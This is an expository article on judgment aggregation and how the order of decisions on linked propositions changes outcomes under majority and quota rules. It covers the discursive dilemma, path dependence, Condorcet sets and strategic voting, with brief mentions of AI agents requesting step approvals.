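# Step-by-step and whole-plan approval of linked actions: how the order of decisions changes the result

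## What does it mean for an approval to depend on order?

Many decisions involve several linked proposals. A cabinet settles several spending lines and a tax rate, a court settles the findings that make up a verdict, and an AI agent (a program that carries out a task through a series of actions) may ask its user to approve each action. The approver can judge the proposals together or one at a time, in different orders. When the proposals constrain one another, these choices can change which ones are approved, even though nobody changes their mind about any of them. Most of the theory comes from judgment aggregation, the study of how a group can combine its members' yes-or-no judgments on linked questions into one consistent set.

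### A government votes on spending and taxes

List (2002), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, works through an example adapted from the philosopher Philip Pettit. A three-member government considers four proposals: to spend more on education, on health care and on defence, and to raise taxes. The members agree that the government can afford any two of the spending increases at current tax rates, but that all three would require the tax rise.

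| | More for education | More for health | More for defence | Raise taxes | All three increases require the tax rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Member 2 | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Member 3 | no | yes | yes | no | yes |

Each member's views are consistent, because each wants two increases and two increases need no new revenue. The government decides by majority vote and honours decisions it has already made.

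Suppose taxes come first. In January all three members vote against the tax rise. In February the education increase wins by two to one, and in March the health increase wins by two to one. In April the government reaches defence, where members 2 and 3 again form a majority in favour. But by then the government has committed itself to two increases and no tax rise, and a third increase would break that commitment, so it turns defence down. The result is more money for education and health, no increase for defence, and no tax rise.

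Now suppose spending comes first. Increases for education, health and defence each pass by two votes to one. All three members then oppose raising taxes, but the government has already committed itself to the three increases, and everyone agrees that these require the extra revenue, so it raises taxes.

The members' views, the majority rule and the habit of honouring earlier decisions are the same in both cases. Four proposals can be taken in 24 orders. If the link between spending and taxes is taken as settled, the decision on the last proposal always goes against the majority vote on it. Six orders put taxes last and end in the tax rise. In the other eighteen, the members refuse the tax rise and drop whichever spending increase comes last.

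The two results also differ in how well they match the members' views. Deciding on taxes first, in the order above, happens to match member 1's views on all four proposals, while members 2 and 3 each get their way on two. Deciding on spending first gives each member their way on two.

### The terms

A *step* is one proposition or action submitted for approval, such as the education increase. A *plan* is the full set or sequence of steps. The *reviewer* is the person, group or program that approves or rejects them; here it is the government as a whole. In *step-by-step review*, the reviewer approves or rejects each step before deciding the later ones. In *whole-plan review*, the reviewer gives a single verdict on the plan or chooses among complete plans.

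A reviewer's *disposition* on a step is the verdict the reviewer would give if considering that step alone. The government's disposition on defence is to accept, because two of its three members favour the increase. Gold and List (2004) point out in *Framing as Path Dependence* that this notion is counterfactual, so a reviewer can have a disposition on a question that has never come up. Earlier decisions may override a disposition, as happened with defence in April.

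The *priority-to-the-past rule* settles when they do. Earlier decisions stand, and later ones must be consistent with them. More exactly, write A for the set of propositions that the reviewer has accepted so far, and p for the one now under consideration:

- If A logically implies p, the reviewer accepts p.
- If A logically implies not-p, the reviewer accepts not-p.
- If A implies neither, the reviewer follows the disposition. A reviewer disposed to accept p adds it to A; otherwise A stays as it was.

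Declining p under the last clause is weaker than accepting not-p, which is a separate question. Because nothing that contradicts A enters A, the final set is consistent whatever the order. The spending-first government ends up with a consistent budget that includes a tax rise its members don't want.

List gives several reasons for following such a rule. Precedent may bind a court, a government that breaks its commitments may lose credibility, and some decisions cost too much to reverse. Sometimes the more important questions also come first, so their answers properly constrain the rest. Under a priority-to-the-present rule, by contrast, the newest verdict stands and the reviewer revises older ones to fit it. The spending-first government would then refuse the tax rise and take back one of its three spending increases, but it would need a separate way to choose which one.

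*Path dependence* means that a reviewer with the same dispositions would accept a different set of propositions if they were considered in a different order. It is *strong* if the reviewer would accept a proposition in one order and its negation in another. The budget example is strongly path-dependent, since one order commits the government to raising taxes and the other commits it to not raising them.

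*Weak* path dependence requires only that the two accepted sets differ, so every strong case is also a weak one. Suppose a planning officer is ready to accept that a site lies in a flood zone and that any site in a flood zone needs a survey, but has no view on whether this site needs one. If the survey question comes last, the two earlier answers imply a yes. If it comes first, the officer leaves it open and does not return to it after the later answers. This case is only weak because the order determines whether a survey is required, but no order produces a finding that the site needs no survey. Weak and strong path dependence coincide when the process yields a definite yes or no on every proposition in every order, as it does in the government's case.

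A single person's judgments can be path-dependent too. List imagines someone who finds each of these claims plausible when considering it alone: young people should be free to decide their own life plans after school; if so, compulsory national service is unjustifiable; national service reduces youth crime; if it does, it is justifiable. If the person considers the claims about freedom first, they conclude that national service is unjustifiable. Once they also accept that it reduces crime, they must reject the claim that reducing crime would justify it. If they start with the claims about crime instead, they conclude that national service is justifiable and deny that young people should be free to choose. Every inference in both orders is valid. Gold and List suggest that some framing effects, in which a change of presentation changes a person's choice, occur because the new presentation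 leads the person to consider the same propositions in a different order.

In the national service case, the problem is that the person's own dispositions cannot all be true together. The government case is more puzzling because each member's views are consistent, and the inconsistency appears only in the combined votes.

### Three judges and a contract

The standard example of that kind of inconsistency is a court case, which List (2009) presents in its simplest form in *The theory of judgment aggregation*. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. All three accept the legal doctrine that the defendant is liable if and only if a contract forbade the defendant to do a certain thing and the defendant did it.

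| | Was there an obligation? | Did the defendant do it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge reasons correctly, but a majority finds an obligation, a majority finds that the defendant did the forbidden thing, and a majority finds no liability. Under the doctrine, those three findings contradict one another. When majority votes on linked propositions conflict in this way even though every voter is consistent, the result is called the *discursive dilemma*, or doctrinal paradox. The court will hold the defendant liable if it votes on the two premises and applies the doctrine to the results, but not if it votes only on the conclusion.

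The court's three majority findings form a *minimal inconsistent set*, meaning that no one can consistently accept all of them, but any smaller selection is consistent. The government's three spending increases and its refusal to raise taxes form such a set of four. List notes that majority voting can produce contradictions whenever the questions before a group contain a minimal inconsistent set with three or more members. With only two, the majorities for each would share at least one voter, and that voter would be inconsistent.

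The discursive dilemma in the judges' table is a clash between majorities that exist at the same moment, so it would be there even if the judges voted on all three questions at once. Path dependence arises when a group resolves the clash by deciding the questions in turn. Suppose the court applies the priority-to-the-past rule. If it decides obligation, then conduct, then liability, it must hold the defendant liable. If it starts with liability, it finds none. If it then decides obligation, it finds that there was one, and must conclude that the defendant did not do the act, although two of the three judges believe the defendant did. If it decides conduct second instead, it finds that the defendant did the act, and must conclude that no contract forbade it. The order therefore determines both the verdict and the official account of what happened.

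### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

To identify path dependence, we compare one order of decisions with another while keeping the reviewer, the dispositions and the rule for resolving conflicts fixed. The two runs of the government example, for instance, differ only in their order. People often use the same term for two other comparisons.

Separate verdicts on the parts of a decision can conflict with a single verdict on the whole, even when order plays no role. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives the example of three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different condition, so each condition passes by two votes to one, but all three employees reject the sacrifice.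 The result is the same whichever condition they discuss first.

Suppose the members vote on the government's budget as a whole, and each approves it only if they accept every part. The spending-first budget loses by three to nil, because every member rejects the tax rise. The taxes-first budget loses by two to one, because only member 1 accepts every part of it. No other complete budget can win under this rule either. Members might well get further if they instead chose among budgets and settled for the least bad, but List's table doesn't show how they would rank them. Whole-plan review can therefore mean a yes-or-no vote on one package or a choice among several, and the yes-or-no vote may leave a group with no budget.

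The remaining comparison is between a reviewer who sees only the current step and one who sees the history. The priority-to-the-past rule requires a record of earlier decisions. If the government had lost its minutes by April and forgotten the earlier votes, it would approve defence by two to one and be committed to three increases and no tax rise, which every member knows to be impossible. A reviewer with no memory gives the same verdicts in every order, so its approvals show no path dependence, but they may be inconsistent with one another. Order starts to matter once the reviewer remembers earlier decisions and insists on consistency with them. Approvals that do not vary with order are therefore not reassuring until we know what the reviewer could see.

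Groups run into this problem even when nobody gives them a set of linked questions. List and Pettit describe a party that decides by majority vote to announce in January that it will cut taxes and in June that it will spend more on defence. In September it must decide whether to cut spending elsewhere, and the two earlier announcements bear on the answer. Pettit (2001) argues in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* that any group that pursues a purpose builds up a record of such judgments. It must then either let the majority decide each new issue and risk contradicting itself, or enforce consistency by letting the old judgments dictate the new one or by revising an old judgment.

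These distinctions help identify what a result is evidence of. If a committee in an experiment approves more when a project arrives in pieces, the result is evidence about the difference between judging parts and judging the whole, and order may have no effect. If a monitor catches more violations once it can read the log of earlier actions, the result is evidence about the effect of memory.

### Where the ideas came from

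Work on this subject began with courts. Kornhauser and Sager (1986), in *Unpacking the Court*, argued that if each judge acts consistently from case to case, so will the court. They found that coherence, the fit among the rulings that make up a body of law, does not carry over so simply, because it also depends on how far the judges share an understanding of what coherence requires. List traces the contract example to Kornhauser and Sager's work and notes that Vacca had published a similar case in 1921. The name "doctrinal paradox" dates from 1992, the year Kornhauser (1992) published *Modeling collegial courts I*, subtitled *Path-dependence*. Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, proposed that judges who face the paradox should discuss it openly and hold a "metavote" on whether to count votes by issue or by outcome.

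Pettit generalized the problem beyond courts and renamed the "doctrinal paradox" the "discursive dilemma". He chose "discursive" because the problem can affect any group that bases its judgments on reasons, and "dilemma" because the group faces a hard choice rather than a strict paradox. List and Pettit then modeled the problem formally and proved that it extends well beyond majority voting.

Their model dealt with simultaneous decisions. Economists, notably Charles Plott in 1973, had already studied path dependence in the choice of one winner from a set of alternatives, but List knew of no formal work on sequential decisions over linked propositions. The 2002 working paper supplied it and proved exactly when the order matters. The *American Political Science Review* published a version under the same title (List 2004).

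## When does the order change what is accepted?

In List's model, the order of decisions can reverse a verdict exactly when the reviewer's dispositions cannot all be true together. If they can all be true together, the order can affect only whether the reviewer reaches a conclusion or leaves the question open, and only when the dispositions leave out something they imply.

### The model in symbols

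Let X be the finite set of propositions the reviewer will consider. If X contains p, it also contains not-p, and it contains nothing that logic alone makes true or false. List describes the reviewer's dispositions with an *acceptance function*, δ, which assigns 1 to each proposition the reviewer is disposed to accept and 0 to every other. If the reviewer has no view on p, then δ(p) and δ(not-p) are both 0. A *decision path* lists all the members of X in some order, p₁, p₂, …, pₖ.

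The reviewer starts with an empty set and applies the priority-to-the-past rule to each pₜ in turn. In *Case I*, earlier acceptances imply pₜ or not-pₜ, and the reviewer ignores δ. In *Case II*, they imply neither, and δ(pₜ) determines whether the reviewer adds pₜ to the set. The outcome is the final set. The path usually represents order in time, but it can also represent order of importance. For example, a court that treats findings of fact as prior to verdicts follows this procedure even if it votes on both in one session.

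The results depend on four properties that a set of dispositions may have. Dispositions are *complete* if, for every pair p and not-p, the reviewer is disposed to accept at least one, and *weakly consistent* if the reviewer is never disposed to accept both. They are *strongly consistent* if everything the reviewer is disposed to accept could be true at once. They are *deductively closed* if the reviewer is disposed to accept every proposition in X that follows from the ones they are disposed to accept.

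Weak consistency is easy to satisfy by accident, because it only rules out accepting a proposition together with its explicit negation. Someone who accepts "it is raining", "if it is raining, the match is off" and "the match is on" satisfies it, even though the three claims cannot all be true.

### Two arguments about national service

The national service example has this structure. In List's full version, the person is also disposed to accept that compulsory national service is justifiable, which brings the total to five claims. The table shows the person's decisions in two different orders. The word "must" marks the steps that fall under Case I.

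| Step | Starting with freedom | Starting with crime |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accepts that young people should be free to decide their own life plans | Accepts that national service reduces youth crime |
| 2 | Accepts that, if so, national service is unjustifiable | Accepts that, if so, national service is justifiable |
| 3 | Must reject the claim that national service is justifiable | Must accept the claim that national service is justifiable |
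| 4 | Accepts that national service reduces youth crime | Accepts that, if young people should be free to decide, national service is unjustifiable |
| 5 | Must reject the claim that reducing crime would justify national service | Must reject the claim that young people should be free to decide |

Starting with freedom overrides two of the five dispositions, and starting with crime overrides only one.

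If the person settles each claim and its denial at the same step, the five claims can come in 120 orders. In 92 of them the person accepts that national service is justifiable, and in the other 28 that it isn't. The split is uneven because the person leans towards "justifiable" from the start, and rejects it only if they have accepted both claims about freedom before they consider justification.

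### When order can reverse a verdict

List's first theorem gives the exact condition for this kind of reversal. For any proposition p, some order leads the reviewer to accept p and another to accept not-p if and only if the reviewer's dispositions are inconsistent *with respect to p*. This means that one consistent group of propositions the reviewer is disposed to accept implies p, while another consistent group implies not-p. For "national service is justifiable", the two groups are the pair of claims about crime and the pair about freedom.

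The proof first shows that a suitable order can lead the reviewer to accept p exactly when some consistent group of the reviewer's dispositions implies p. If such a group exists, a path can begin with its members and then take up p. Because the group is consistent, accepting some members never rules out another, so the reviewer accepts them all and then has to accept p. Conversely, if the reviewer accepts p on some path, then either the reviewer was disposed to accept it or earlier acceptances implied it, and those acceptances trace back to dispositions in the same way. Applying this result to p and to not-p gives the theorem.

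Any inconsistency in a reviewer's dispositions produces at least one proposition of this kind. Suppose we collect propositions the reviewer is disposed to accept, one at a time, for as long as they remain consistent. If the dispositions as a whole are inconsistent, some proposition q will not fit. The collection then implies not-q, while q alone implies q. The effect is local, though, so a person with conflicting dispositions about national service may still have stable views on fishing quotas.

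For a reviewer who takes exactly one side on every question, List restates the condition as a failure of deductive closure. The person in the example is disposed to accept both claims about freedom but not the conclusion that follows from them. If that person worked out what each pair of claims implies, the contradiction would be obvious.

### When order can only leave a gap

If the dispositions are strongly consistent, the reviewer cannot accept p under one order and its negation under another. List proves that, in this case, the order still affects whether the reviewer accepts p if and only if the dispositions imply p but do not include it. The planning officer who had no view on whether a site needs a survey is an example.

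The officer's case shows one direction of the proof, because any proposition that the dispositions imply but omit can be considered either before or after its premises. For the other direction, suppose the dispositions include everything they imply. Then any proposition the reviewer could accept in some order is already one of the dispositions. It could be rejected only if earlier acceptances implied its negation, which cannot happen when the dispositions are consistent.

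In this model, the order of decisions does not change what a reviewer accepts if the reviewer's dispositions are both complete and strongly consistent. If p follows from what such a reviewer accepts, consistency rules out also accepting not-p, so completeness requires accepting p. The dispositions therefore already include everything they imply, and the reviewer's decisions match them in any order.

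List says that how many people meet that standard is an empirical question. Gold and List discuss an experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two vaccination programmes for a disease expected to kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. In this version, 72% chose the certain programme. Another group read about the same programmes, described by how many people would die, and 78% of them chose the gamble.

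Gold and List can explain such a result by a change of order only if people also hold dispositions that implicitly conflict. The experiment recorded only final choices, so it is good evidence that choices change with the description, but only weak evidence that order is the reason. Tversky and Kahneman instead propose that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that the description changes this point. Their explanation doesn't require a sequence of propositions.

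### Why a group of consistent reviewers is not immune

An individual can in principle get rid of order effects by thinking harder. A group that faces a discursive dilemma cannot, because its members are already consistent. List proves that this is not a peculiarity of majority voting. No way of counting votes can guarantee the same result in every order under three conditions:

- Voters may hold any complete and consistent combination of views.
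- Every voter has equal weight.
- The group reaches a verdict on every proposition.

His framework also requires the group to decide every proposition by the same counting rule, using only the votes on that proposition.

The proof uses the pattern of votes from the contract case. Write P for the claim that there was an obligation and Q for the claim that the defendant did the act. Among the three judges, P, Q and "not both P and Q" each have two supporters. A rule that counts everyone equally and works the same way for every proposition must therefore accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, the group's judgments contradict each other. If it accepts none, it must still accept either "both P and Q" or its negation, so it accepts "both P and Q" without accepting P. The same result holds for larger odd-sized groups if the extra voters come in pairs that cancel out. For even-sized groups,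 List constructs a tie between "both P and Q" and its negation, so the rule has to accept both or neither.

Any proposition can come first in some order, and no earlier decision then constrains it. If order never mattered, the outcome would therefore have to match the group's dispositions on every proposition. The procedure always produces a consistent outcome, and the third condition makes it complete, so the group's dispositions would have to be complete and consistent for every possible set of votes. In the example of the three judges they are not, so order can change the outcome.

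The theorem shows that under any such rule, the order changes the result for some combinations of views, though not necessarily all. Peleg and Zamir (2017), in *Sequential aggregation of judgments*, trace List's negative conclusions to the requirement that the group consider each proposition's votes in isolation. They replace it with a weaker requirement that lets votes on other, logically relevant issues count. They prove that majority voting under the priority-to-the-past rule, with the order of the issues fixed, satisfies this weaker requirement. The procedure also treats voters equally, decides every issue and never produces contradictory decisions.

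This changes which properties we ask for, but the result still depends on the order of decisions. Peleg and Zamir acknowledge this and show it with the contract case. They reply that decisions usually come with a natural order. For example, a court asks whether there was a valid contract before it asks whether anyone broke it, and a cabinet takes issues as they arrive. That reply is fair where the calendar or the subject fixes the order, but weaker where someone draws up the agenda. The procedure is still in use. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) applies it to propositions in modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, and shows how to carry out the consistency check at each step efficiently.

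### Whether to act against country X

Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, extend the analysis from majority voting to a much wider family of rules. Their running example is a three-member government that considers these propositions:

- *a*: country X has weapons of mass destruction.
- *b*: the government should take action against country X.
- *b if and only if a*: the government should take action if X has such weapons, and only then.

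| | a | b if and only if a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Member 2 | no | no | yes |
| Member 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | no | yes | yes |

Suppose the government starts with the facts. It finds by two votes to one that X has no such weapons, and accepts by two to one that action is right if and only if X has them. It must then conclude that it should not act, although two of its members favour action.

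Suppose instead that the government starts with the action. It decides by two to one to act, and again accepts by two to one that action is right if and only if X has the weapons. It must then conclude that X has them, although two of its three members believe otherwise. Dietrich and List find this order more disturbing, because the government derives a fact about the world from its decision to act.

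If the government leaves the principle until last, it finds that X has no weapons, decides to act anyway, and has to reject the principle. As in the budget example, whichever proposition comes last is decided against the majority view on it. Here each of the three results also matches one member's complete views: member 3's if *b* comes last, member 1's if *a* does, and member 2's if the principle does.

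### Testing a rule without running it in every order

A *quota rule* gives each proposition p a threshold m(p) and accepts p when at least m(p) of the n voters accept it. Majority voting uses the same threshold for every proposition, but a group might demand more support for a constitutional amendment than for an ordinary law. A *sequential quota rule* applies these thresholds one proposition at a time, under the priority-to-the-past rule.

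Dietrich and List compare each sequential rule with the matching simultaneous rule, which applies the same thresholds to each proposition separately and ignores the links between them. They prove that no two orders can produce contradictory verdicts if and only if the simultaneous rule gives a consistent result for every possible set of votes. The outcome is the same in every order if and only if the simultaneous result is always both consistent and deductively closed. When both conditions hold, the group has accepted at each step exactly those propositions considered so far that the simultaneous rule accepts.

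This reduces a question about a huge number of orders to one about a single vote count. It also yields a test that uses only the thresholds. The simultaneous rule is always consistent if and only if every minimal inconsistent set Z satisfies

sum of m(p) over all p in Z > n × (|Z| − 1),

where |Z| is the number of propositions in Z.

The inequality comes from counting rejections. The members of Z cannot all be true, so each consistent voter rejects at least one, and the n voters together cast at least n rejections. If the group accepted every member of Z, each p in Z would have at least m(p) supporters and so at most n − m(p) rejections, and the total would be at most the sum of n − m(p) over Z. If that sum is less than n, the group cannot accept all of Z. If it is n or more, the rejections can be distributed among the voters so that the group accepts every member of Z, and the rule can produce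 a contradiction.

In the example, not-a, b and "b if and only if a" form a minimal inconsistent set of three propositions. With three voters, each proposition has a majority threshold of two, so the three thresholds add up to 6. The inequality requires a sum greater than 3 × 2 = 6, so majority voting narrowly fails it.

Setting different thresholds for different propositions doesn't help here if the government must decide everything. To accept exactly one of p and not-p every time, their thresholds must add up to n + 1. Two of the minimal inconsistent sets contain "b if and only if a", and together they also contain a, not-a, b and not-b once each. Adding the inequalities for these two sets shows that the threshold for "b if and only if a" must be n. Two other sets do the same for its negation. The two thresholds then add up to 2n, which is more than n + 1 for any group of two or more. If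 "if and only if" is replaced with "if a, then b", Dietrich and List find that exactly one set of thresholds works, a rule they call questionable. It lets a single voter's belief commit the whole group to action, but requires a unanimous vote to find that X has the weapons.

### How many propositions does it take to make a contradiction?

When every proposition has the same threshold m, the inequality becomes m > n − n/|Z|. The requirement is strictest for the largest minimal inconsistent set. Dietrich and List call its size *z* and use it as a simple measure of how complex the links between the propositions are. A common threshold rules out contradictory verdicts if and only if m > n − n/z. The threshold must therefore exceed two thirds of the voters when z is 3, three quarters when z is 4, and nine tenths when z is 10.

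A z of 2 means that every contradiction can be traced to two propositions that conflict. Linked questions can have this structure. Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2011), in *The Condorcet set*, imagine a population in which 20% want no inheritance tax, 35% want a rate of 10% and 45% want a rate of 50%. Suppose they vote on whether the rate should be at least 10% and whether it should be at least 50%. The questions are linked because nobody can consistently answer yes to at least 50% and no to at least 10%. That pair of answers is the only possible contradiction. Since 80% support a rate of at least 10% and 55% oppose a rate of at least 50%, the result is the same whichever question comes first.

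Majority voting is no longer safe when z is 3 or more. The contract case has a z of 3 if the judges treat the legal doctrine as fixed. The government budget has a z of 4 if everyone treats the link between spending and taxes as fixed, and 5 if that link is also open to a vote. Ranking options by pairwise votes gives a z equal to the number of options, because the largest contradiction is a cycle that runs through all of them. The familiar problem where majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A is therefore a special case, with a z of 3.

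Groups of two and four are exceptions. In a group of two, a majority means both members, so majority voting is unanimity and order never matters. In a group of four, a majority means three, so at most one voter rejects each accepted proposition. Three accepted propositions therefore receive at most three rejections in total, but they can contradict each other only if each of the four voters rejects at least one. So majority voting in a group of four never produces contradictory verdicts when z is 3, though it can when z is 4.

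Even so, order can change the result for a group of four when z is 3. Suppose four engineers vote on whether a bridge is old, whether it is overloaded, and whether it is both. Two think it is both, one thinks it is only old, and one thinks it is only overloaded. "Old" and "overloaded" each get three votes, while "both" and "not both" get two each. If "both" comes last, the engineers have to accept it. If "both" and "not both" come first, neither passes, and the engineers then accept "old" and "overloaded" without ever accepting "both". With a common threshold, the result is the same in every order only if the threshold is unanimity, or if it is above half and z is at most 2. Dietrich and List also show that, under mild conditions, order-independent rules are the ones that give voters no reason to misreport their views.

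These tests show whether the order could change the result under some set of votes, but not how often it does. A z of 3, for example, means only that such effects are possible under majority voting. A particular set of votes without ties can be checked more directly because, as Nehring and colleagues point out, sequential majority voting is path-dependent whenever the issue-by-issue majorities contradict one another. A committee could therefore find out whether its agenda would matter by polling its members on every issue before deciding any.

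### What the model assumes

These theorems assume that the reviewer's views stay fixed throughout and that the reviewer notices every implication of every earlier decision. In practice, an early decision may persuade people, or new information may arrive between January and April, and the outcome may then vary with the order for reasons unrelated to the theorems. Gold and List relax the second assumption for individuals. In their account, a conflict matters only if the person perceives it, and the person may stop before considering all the relevant propositions.

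In these theorems, each verdict is either yes or no. List thinks this fits normative claims better than factual ones, about which people hold degrees of belief. He suggests an extension that would allow any value between 0 (no) and 1 (yes). Earlier decisions are also binding, so the theorems do not cover a group that reopens them when a conflict appears.

The logic also matters. In the model, denying "b if and only if a" means asserting that exactly one of a and b is true. A minister who rejects that principle may mean only the weaker claim that weapons are not the right test for action. Dietrich and List note that on this more natural reading the denial is compatible with any view about a and b, and their proof that no thresholds work for the example no longer applies. The majority votes in the example still contradict one another, because not-a, b and the principle are inconsistent on either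 reading.

The thresholds stay the same whatever the group has already approved. A referee for Dietrich and List's paper objected that military interventions are costly, so a government that has approved several might reasonably demand more votes for the next one. Dietrich and List accept the point and leave it to future research.

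## How far can the order move the result, and who can exploit it?

The order of votes can lead a group to several different outcomes, but not to every outcome. Nehring and colleagues identify which outcomes are possible when a group votes by majority under the priority-to-the-past rule and no vote ends in a tie. Some order of votes produces an outcome if and only if that outcome belongs to the *Condorcet set*. A consistent outcome belongs to this set if no other consistent outcome agrees with the majority on all the same issues and on at least one more.

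### The four budgets

In the government spending case, the majority accepts all three spending increases and rejects the tax rise. Four yes-or-no proposals allow 16 combinations of answers, and the majority's combination is the only impossible one. The Condorcet set contains four of the other 15.

| Outcome | Where it overrides the majority | Orders that produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Education and health, no tax rise | Defence | 6 |
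| Education and defence, no tax rise | Health | 6 |
| Health and defence, no tax rise | Education | 6 |
| All three increases and a tax rise | Taxes | 6 |

Every other consistent budget goes against the majority on two or more proposals, when going against it on one would have been enough. For example, no order produces an increase for education alone, because the health increase also has majority support and the two are affordable together.

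A fifth outcome is possible if the government also votes on whether the spending increases require a tax rise. When that vote comes last, the government approves all three increases, refuses the tax rise and then has to deny that the increases require one, although every member believes they do.

The proof that every order ends in the Condorcet set compares the result of any order, x, with any consistent outcome y that agrees with the majority wherever x does. At each step where x follows the majority, so does y. Where x overrides the majority, earlier decisions have made the majority's verdict impossible. Since y contains the same earlier decisions, it must override the majority there too. The two outcomes are therefore identical, so no consistent outcome can agree with the majority everywhere x does and on some further issue as well.

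Conversely, any outcome in the set can be reached by voting first on the issues where it agrees with the majority. The majority's verdicts on those issues are consistent with one another, so they all pass. The final result therefore agrees with the majority on at least those issues, and by definition that outcome is the only consistent one that does.

The argument applies equally to a single person who has a definite disposition on every question. In the national service example, there are four possible outcomes, and the person finds national service justifiable in two of them but not in the other two.

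### When every issue can go either way

Each of the government's four proposals passes in some orders and fails in others. Nehring and colleagues call this *global indeterminacy*. They prove that an issue can go either way exactly when it belongs to a minimal inconsistent set of majority verdicts. The group can overturn the majority on that issue by deciding the rest of the set first. Global indeterminacy occurs when every issue on the agenda belongs to such a set.

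Rankings are especially vulnerable. Suppose a third of the voters rank four options A, B, C, D, another third rank them B, C, D, A, and the rest C, D, A, B. The group votes on pairs of options. Five of the 24 possible rankings are in the Condorcet set, and for any two options, some of the five rank one higher and some rank the other higher. The group reaches one of the five, D, A, B, C, by voting that D beats A, A beats B and B beats C, each by two thirds to one third. D must then rank above C, although every voter prefers C to D.

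Reversing a single majority, the one for A over B, would remove every contradiction in this example. McKelvey's 1979 theorem describes a similar fragility when the options form a continuous space, where majority voting is almost always globally indeterminate. Nehring and colleagues therefore ask in which other problems one misplaced majority can leave the outcome of every issue open.

When voters sort objects into categories, the order of the votes can determine whether any given pair ends up together or apart. This can happen if a majority sorts the objects into two separate groups but also puts one object from each group together.

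The order usually matters less when choosing a committee. Suppose there are seven candidates for at most three seats, and five of them have majority support. Any three of those five can be elected under some order, which makes ten possible committees, but no order elects either of the other two candidates. A single mistaken majority can make every candidate's place depend on the order only if the minimum is one member or the maximum is one less than the number of candidates. The government's budget is like the second case, because the majority has four verdicts and any three of them are consistent.

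The order matters even less when a group divides a fixed sum. Suppose three people want to split 100 units between education, health and defence as 50–40–10, 60–20–20 and 20–50–30. They vote on propositions such as "education should get at least 45". The median amounts are 50, 40 and 20, which add up to 110, so deciding each amount separately by majority would overspend by ten units. Whatever order they vote in, education gets between 40 and 50, health between 30 and 40, and defence between 10 and 20. The order can change the outcome of only 30 of the 300 propositions.

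In general, no order can move an item further from its median than the difference between the sum of the medians and the fixed total. Global indeterminacy requires a median of zero for every item, which can happen when each voter wants to fund only a few items and they choose different ones. The limit applies only to votes on amounts within a fixed total, so it does not help a government that votes on whole programmes.

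### Choosing the order

Nehring and colleagues suggest that the size of the Condorcet set measures the role of historical accident when events determine the order, and the number of results a person can choose from when that person sets the order.

A defence minister who controls the government's agenda can secure the defence increase by putting taxes last, but this also leads to a tax rise that nobody wants. Putting education or health last secures the defence increase without the tax rise. An opponent of military spending would put defence last. In the country X case, a member who wants action would have the government decide on action before it considers whether X has the weapons.

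The same opportunity exists with a single reviewer. Someone who wants to defend national service can raise the claims about crime first. List compares this to work by Aragones and colleagues on rhetoric, in which a speaker changes a listener's beliefs by reorganizing what the listener already knows.

### A false vote on an early step

A voter who cannot change the order can sometimes get the same effect by voting against their own view. List's example is the same government, which decides on taxes first and has to reject defence in April. Member 3 favours both health and defence but cares most about defence.

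Suppose member 3 votes against the health increase in March. Member 2 opposes it too, so it fails. The government has then approved only one increase, and members 2 and 3 can pass the defence increase in April. Member 3 has given up the health increase to get the defence increase. Honest voting would have produced the same budget if the health vote had come last.

Dietrich and List give a similar example, in which a three-member government decides whether to act over weapons that country X may have. If the government settles the facts first, it decides not to act, although member 2 wants it to. Member 2 can reverse this by pretending to believe that X has the weapons and to accept the principle that weapons are the test for action. A majority then finds that X has the weapons, and the government must act, although two members privately believe there are none. The false vote on the principle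 doesn't affect the result, because the principle would have passed anyway, but it keeps member 2's stated views consistent.

List proves that no voter can gain from a false vote if the honest votes would give the same result in every order. He assumes that extra support never counts against a proposition, and that a voter never prefers an outcome to one that matches their own views at least as well on every issue.

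The converse fails for particular sets of votes. If 100 people held each of the three members' views, the order would matter just as much, but health would pass by 200 votes to 100, so no single voter could stop it. A bloc of 51 supporters would have to switch to produce a majority against. List notes that under certain conditions, strong path dependence does give some coalition a reason to misreport its views.

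Dietrich and List obtain a near-equivalence by considering all possible votes at once. A sequential quota rule is *strategy-proof* if no voter can ever do better by misreporting, whatever the others do. They prove that such a rule is strategy-proof if and only if it is path-independent, under two conditions:

- The rule must either decide every issue or always accept whatever follows from the propositions it has accepted.
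- Its stated thresholds must be the ones that actually operate. Suppose a group first accepts p by simple majority, then considers not-p with a stated threshold of one vote. If there is an odd number of voters, not-p really needs a majority, because any smaller group of supporters has already lost the vote on p. Restating the threshold fixes the problem without changing any result.

In an odd-sized group, sequential majority voting can reward false votes on exactly the agendas where the order can change the result. This is because a rule gives nobody a reason to misreport only if the votes on one proposition never affect the verdict on another, and a vote on health that can block defence violates this condition. Fixing the order by law therefore stops the chair from choosing an order to get a preferred result, but voters may still gain by voting falsely. Sequential unanimity is always strategy-proof,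 but it can leave many questions undecided.

### When everyone looks ahead

In List's example only member 3 votes strategically. Xia, Conitzer and Lang, in *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes*, study what happens when every voter does. The voters decide a series of yes-or-no issues by majority. Any combination of answers is possible, so the issues are linked by the voters' preferences instead of by logic. For instance, the owners of a building may feel differently about a new lift once they have voted to spend heavily on the roof.

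The voters know the order and each other's preferences, and they know that everyone will vote rationally, so they can reason backwards. At the last vote only two outcomes remain, and each voter supports the one they prefer. At each earlier vote, everyone can predict where a yes and a no would lead, so they are again choosing between two final outcomes, as in a knockout tournament.

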